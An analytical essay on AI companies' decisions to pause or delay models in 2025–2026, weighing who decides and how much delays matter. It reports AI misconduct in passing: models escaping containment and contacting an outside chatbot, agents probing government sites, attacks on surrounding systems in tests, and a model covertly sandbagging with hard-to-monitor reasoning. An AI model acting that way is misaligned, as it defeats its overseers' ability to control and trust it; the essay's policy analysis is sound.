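Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversation to verified adults starting in December. The Wall Street Journal reported that Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, told colleagues she opposed the plan and doubted that the company could keep erotic content away from teenagers. OpenAI fired her in January 2026. The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, and she said the reason it gave for firing her was false.

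The experts who advised OpenAI on users' wellbeing also objected that month, according to the same newspaper. It reported that the system for estimating users' ages had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. The newspaper estimated that roughly 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT each week, so an error of that size would have given about 12 million of them access to the feature. OpenAI postponed the feature twice. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely to concentrate on its main products, after employees and investors had raised concerns.

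So the objectors got their way, but only after OpenAI had decided that "adult mode" wasn't worth much to it. It is hard to say how the argument would have ended if the feature had been central to the company's revenue.

Altman himself had delayed an earlier launch. In July 2025 OpenAI was about to release an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The company ran more safety tests and released the model in August. Nobody is known to have pressed Altman to wait, and the delay held back a free product for less than a month.

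OpenAI gave up more with GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of the GPT-6 Astra model it had launched at the start of September 2026. It had planned to release the new version in October, but on 28 September it said it was holding the model back because of concerns its researchers had raised. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour. The company never released it. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

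In July, OpenAI had put its safety staff under the executive who also runs research, which should have made a refusal like this harder. Two months later, the researchers' objections still prevailed. The merger may have given safety staff the influence OpenAI said it would. But the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, when the company had good reason to look careful. It isn't clear from published accounts who made the decision or whether anyone argued against it.

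### OpenAI's two pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

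OpenAI applied a rule only on 7 August, when it decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed Astra's development for that reason, and quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. But Altman had already been talking about a pause in July, so the break-in had stopped some training before OpenAI applied the threshold.

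OpenAI published a full account on 18 August. Fortune described the pause as the first time the company had stopped any AI development over safety. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. It said the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs for longer.

Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI flagged it as possibly Critical. The delay seems to have improved the model. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task, the previous model attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When researchers told Astra to underperform on tests without being caught,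 it succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it was still investigating, which in an ordinary company would look like a signed risk acceptance.

Anthropic had taken the opposite position in August, arguing in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary if staff followed them. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, after someone accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet. Each company was judging its own safeguards, and outsiders had little way to tell which was right.

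OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training contacted an outside chatbot. The automatic shutdown failed, so a person had to stop the run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the new defences by attacking them itself. OpenAI also abandoned the model that had contacted the chatbot and planned to train a new one. According to OpenAI, the pause ended on 1 October.

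OpenAI announced this pause on 25 September, five days after it started. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

Political pressure was building throughout. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported that members of Congress stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after the August disclosures. The Senate later opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. No regulator ordered either pause, but a company that expects new laws has an incentive to show that it can stop on its own. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of political pressure.

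In early September, Altman also talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A joint pause would have addressed the objection that pausing alone only helps competitors, but it carries a legal risk because competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. TechSpot links Altman's support for a slowdown to an antitrust lawsuit.

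### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He said the company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment, meaning that it does what its developers intend, and better protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

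He also announced an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to research how to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow the loop in which each AI model helps build the next.

Nobody outside the company is known to have demanded the delay, and Anthropic seems to have had commercial reasons to avoid it. It had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks, Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the summer some of its investors had wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, according to a report cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. In February the company had dropped its formal promise to pause, so no rule of its own required it to wait.

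Critics have two complaints. The first is that outsiders can't check whether the delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on a LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on the later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody inside would report it. Outside evaluators with access to the company's training schedule could settle the question.

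The second complaint is that the six-week delay is too small to matter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of how quickly AI research speeds itself up to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research, so the run will presumably start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

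In the same model, the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up for every new system, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day version would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure is not independent support. They explain that a wait achieves little because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse.

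| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay (AI Futures Project's model) |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI industry to a car driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei ought to stop but is offering only to slow from 90 km/h to about 85. Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

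These estimates measure the wrong thing if the delay was mainly meant to prevent theft. The delay does very little to slow AI down, but six weeks spent guarding the weights could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day, provided that fewer people could steal them. Amodei hasn't published anything that would let outsiders judge how much harder theft has become.

### What decided each case

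The last column of this table is a judgement from public accounts, and participants might well disagree with it.

| Case | Who raised the concern | What happened | What seems to have decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Nobody beforehand | Microsoft ran the test without approval | Nothing enforced the rule |
| GPT-4o tests, May 2024 | Safety staff | OpenAI launched on the planned date | The launch date |
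| Superalignment team, 2023–24 | Jan Leike | The team never got its computing power | Executives' control of resources |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers | OpenAI launched it, then withdrew it | Good scores and user ratings |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Sam Altman | OpenAI delayed it for under a month | The chief executive's judgement |
| Adult mode, 2025–26 | Policy staff and advisers | OpenAI shelved it | Commercial priorities, with objections from several sides |
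| First training pause, summer 2026 | Researchers, after a break-in | Some training stopped for two weeks, some for longer | An incident, then a rule |
| Second training pause, September 2026 | Staff alerted by monitoring software | Training stopped for 11 days | An incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers | OpenAI never released it | A safety standard, under political pressure |
| Training delay, November 2026 | Anthropic's leaders | Pretraining moved to January | The leaders' judgement |

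When companies launched despite objections, nothing bad had happened yet, and the objectors could point to little more than a shortened timetable or a feeling. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed real incidents. Companies also had less to lose from stopping in some cases than in others. Delaying GPT-4o in 2024 would have given Google that week's attention, whereas adult mode was a sideline and the open-weight model earned nothing. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. Executives could have privately weighed these decisions the same way throughout, with safety staff winning more often in 2026 because they had better evidence or were asking companies to give up less.

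That explanation is incomplete. OpenAI's summer pause did hurt the company, and Anthropic delayed its next main model though no incident forced it to. The companies' attitudes have probably changed as well.

### How the views on who should decide hold up

The April 2025 case best supports moving first, because OpenAI found out within days what its tests had missed. But supporters of moving first also distinguish reversible from irreversible decisions, and that distinction explains the record better than speed does. Altman delayed the open-weight model because he could not recall it once it was released. Training was supposed to be reversible because nobody outside the company had access to the model, but the break-ins showed that a model can do lasting damage before launch.

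OpenAI's launches in 2024 and 2025 lend some support to the case for a veto, because the company heard the objections and launched anyway. There is no public example of a safety group at an AI company using a formal veto against its chief executive's wishes, so there is no public evidence of what one would achieve. The joint safety board's power of approval failed because Microsoft ignored it. OpenAI's directors used the strongest power anyone has used in these disputes, but their decision lasted five days because the staff and the largest investor opposed it.

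In practice the companies have left the decision to executives, the equivalent of business ownership. Their choices in 2026 are better than a pessimist would have predicted, but they have mostly acted after something went wrong. Altman says a breach had to happen before he felt the danger viscerally. Learning from failures is tolerable when the risk is a break-in at a software company, but it is a poor way to learn about biological weapons, because the first failure could be a catastrophe.

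**Rules agreed beforehand** have a mixed record. OpenAI's Critical threshold gave it a reason to slow Astra that rivals and investors could understand, and the monitoring alarm of 20 September went off without anyone having to argue for it. Yet OpenAI began its first pause before it applied the threshold, and by mid-August it was already rewriting the document that contained the threshold. Anthropic abandoned its rule and paused anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Leaders who delay a launch voluntarily can choose not to do so the next time.

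A stricter rule may not solve this. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, considers a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. It argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. The auditors would therefore rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and would end up approving unsafe models. This is a forecast, and no company has yet run such a system, but it fits what happened with GPT-4o in 2024, when staff finished the tests and the model passed in time for its launch party.

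### Disputes that leave no record

Most disagreements over a launch are probably settled privately. A researcher objects, the product team changes the model or waits two weeks, and no journalist hears of it. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working version of its Claude chatbot but held it back for more safety testing, so OpenAI's ChatGPT reached the public first. The public learned of that decision later, and only because Anthropic had become famous enough for reporters to ask about its past.

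Press coverage could lead readers to conclude that safety staff usually lose disputes, even if they usually win. Suppose, using invented figures, that safety staff win 70% of disputes, and that 5% of their losses reach the press but only 1% of their wins do, because losing makes people angry. Then 1.5% of all disputes become public as defeats and 0.7% as victories, so about two-thirds of the stories describe defeats.

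Now suppose that lawmakers start asking questions and companies find it useful to announce their pauses, so that 10% of the wins become public. Safety staff win no more often than before, but wins now make up more than 80% of the stories. This may partly explain the apparent turn towards caution in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic announced most of the recent stops themselves, while former employees and reporters revealed most of the earlier defeats. The change isn't only a matter of publicity, since the incidents did stop real training runs, but nobody knows how large it is.

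OpenAI could easily improve the evidence by publishing each year how many times its Safety Advisory Group advised against a release or asked for more tests, and how often the company's leaders went ahead anyway. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI could check these figures.
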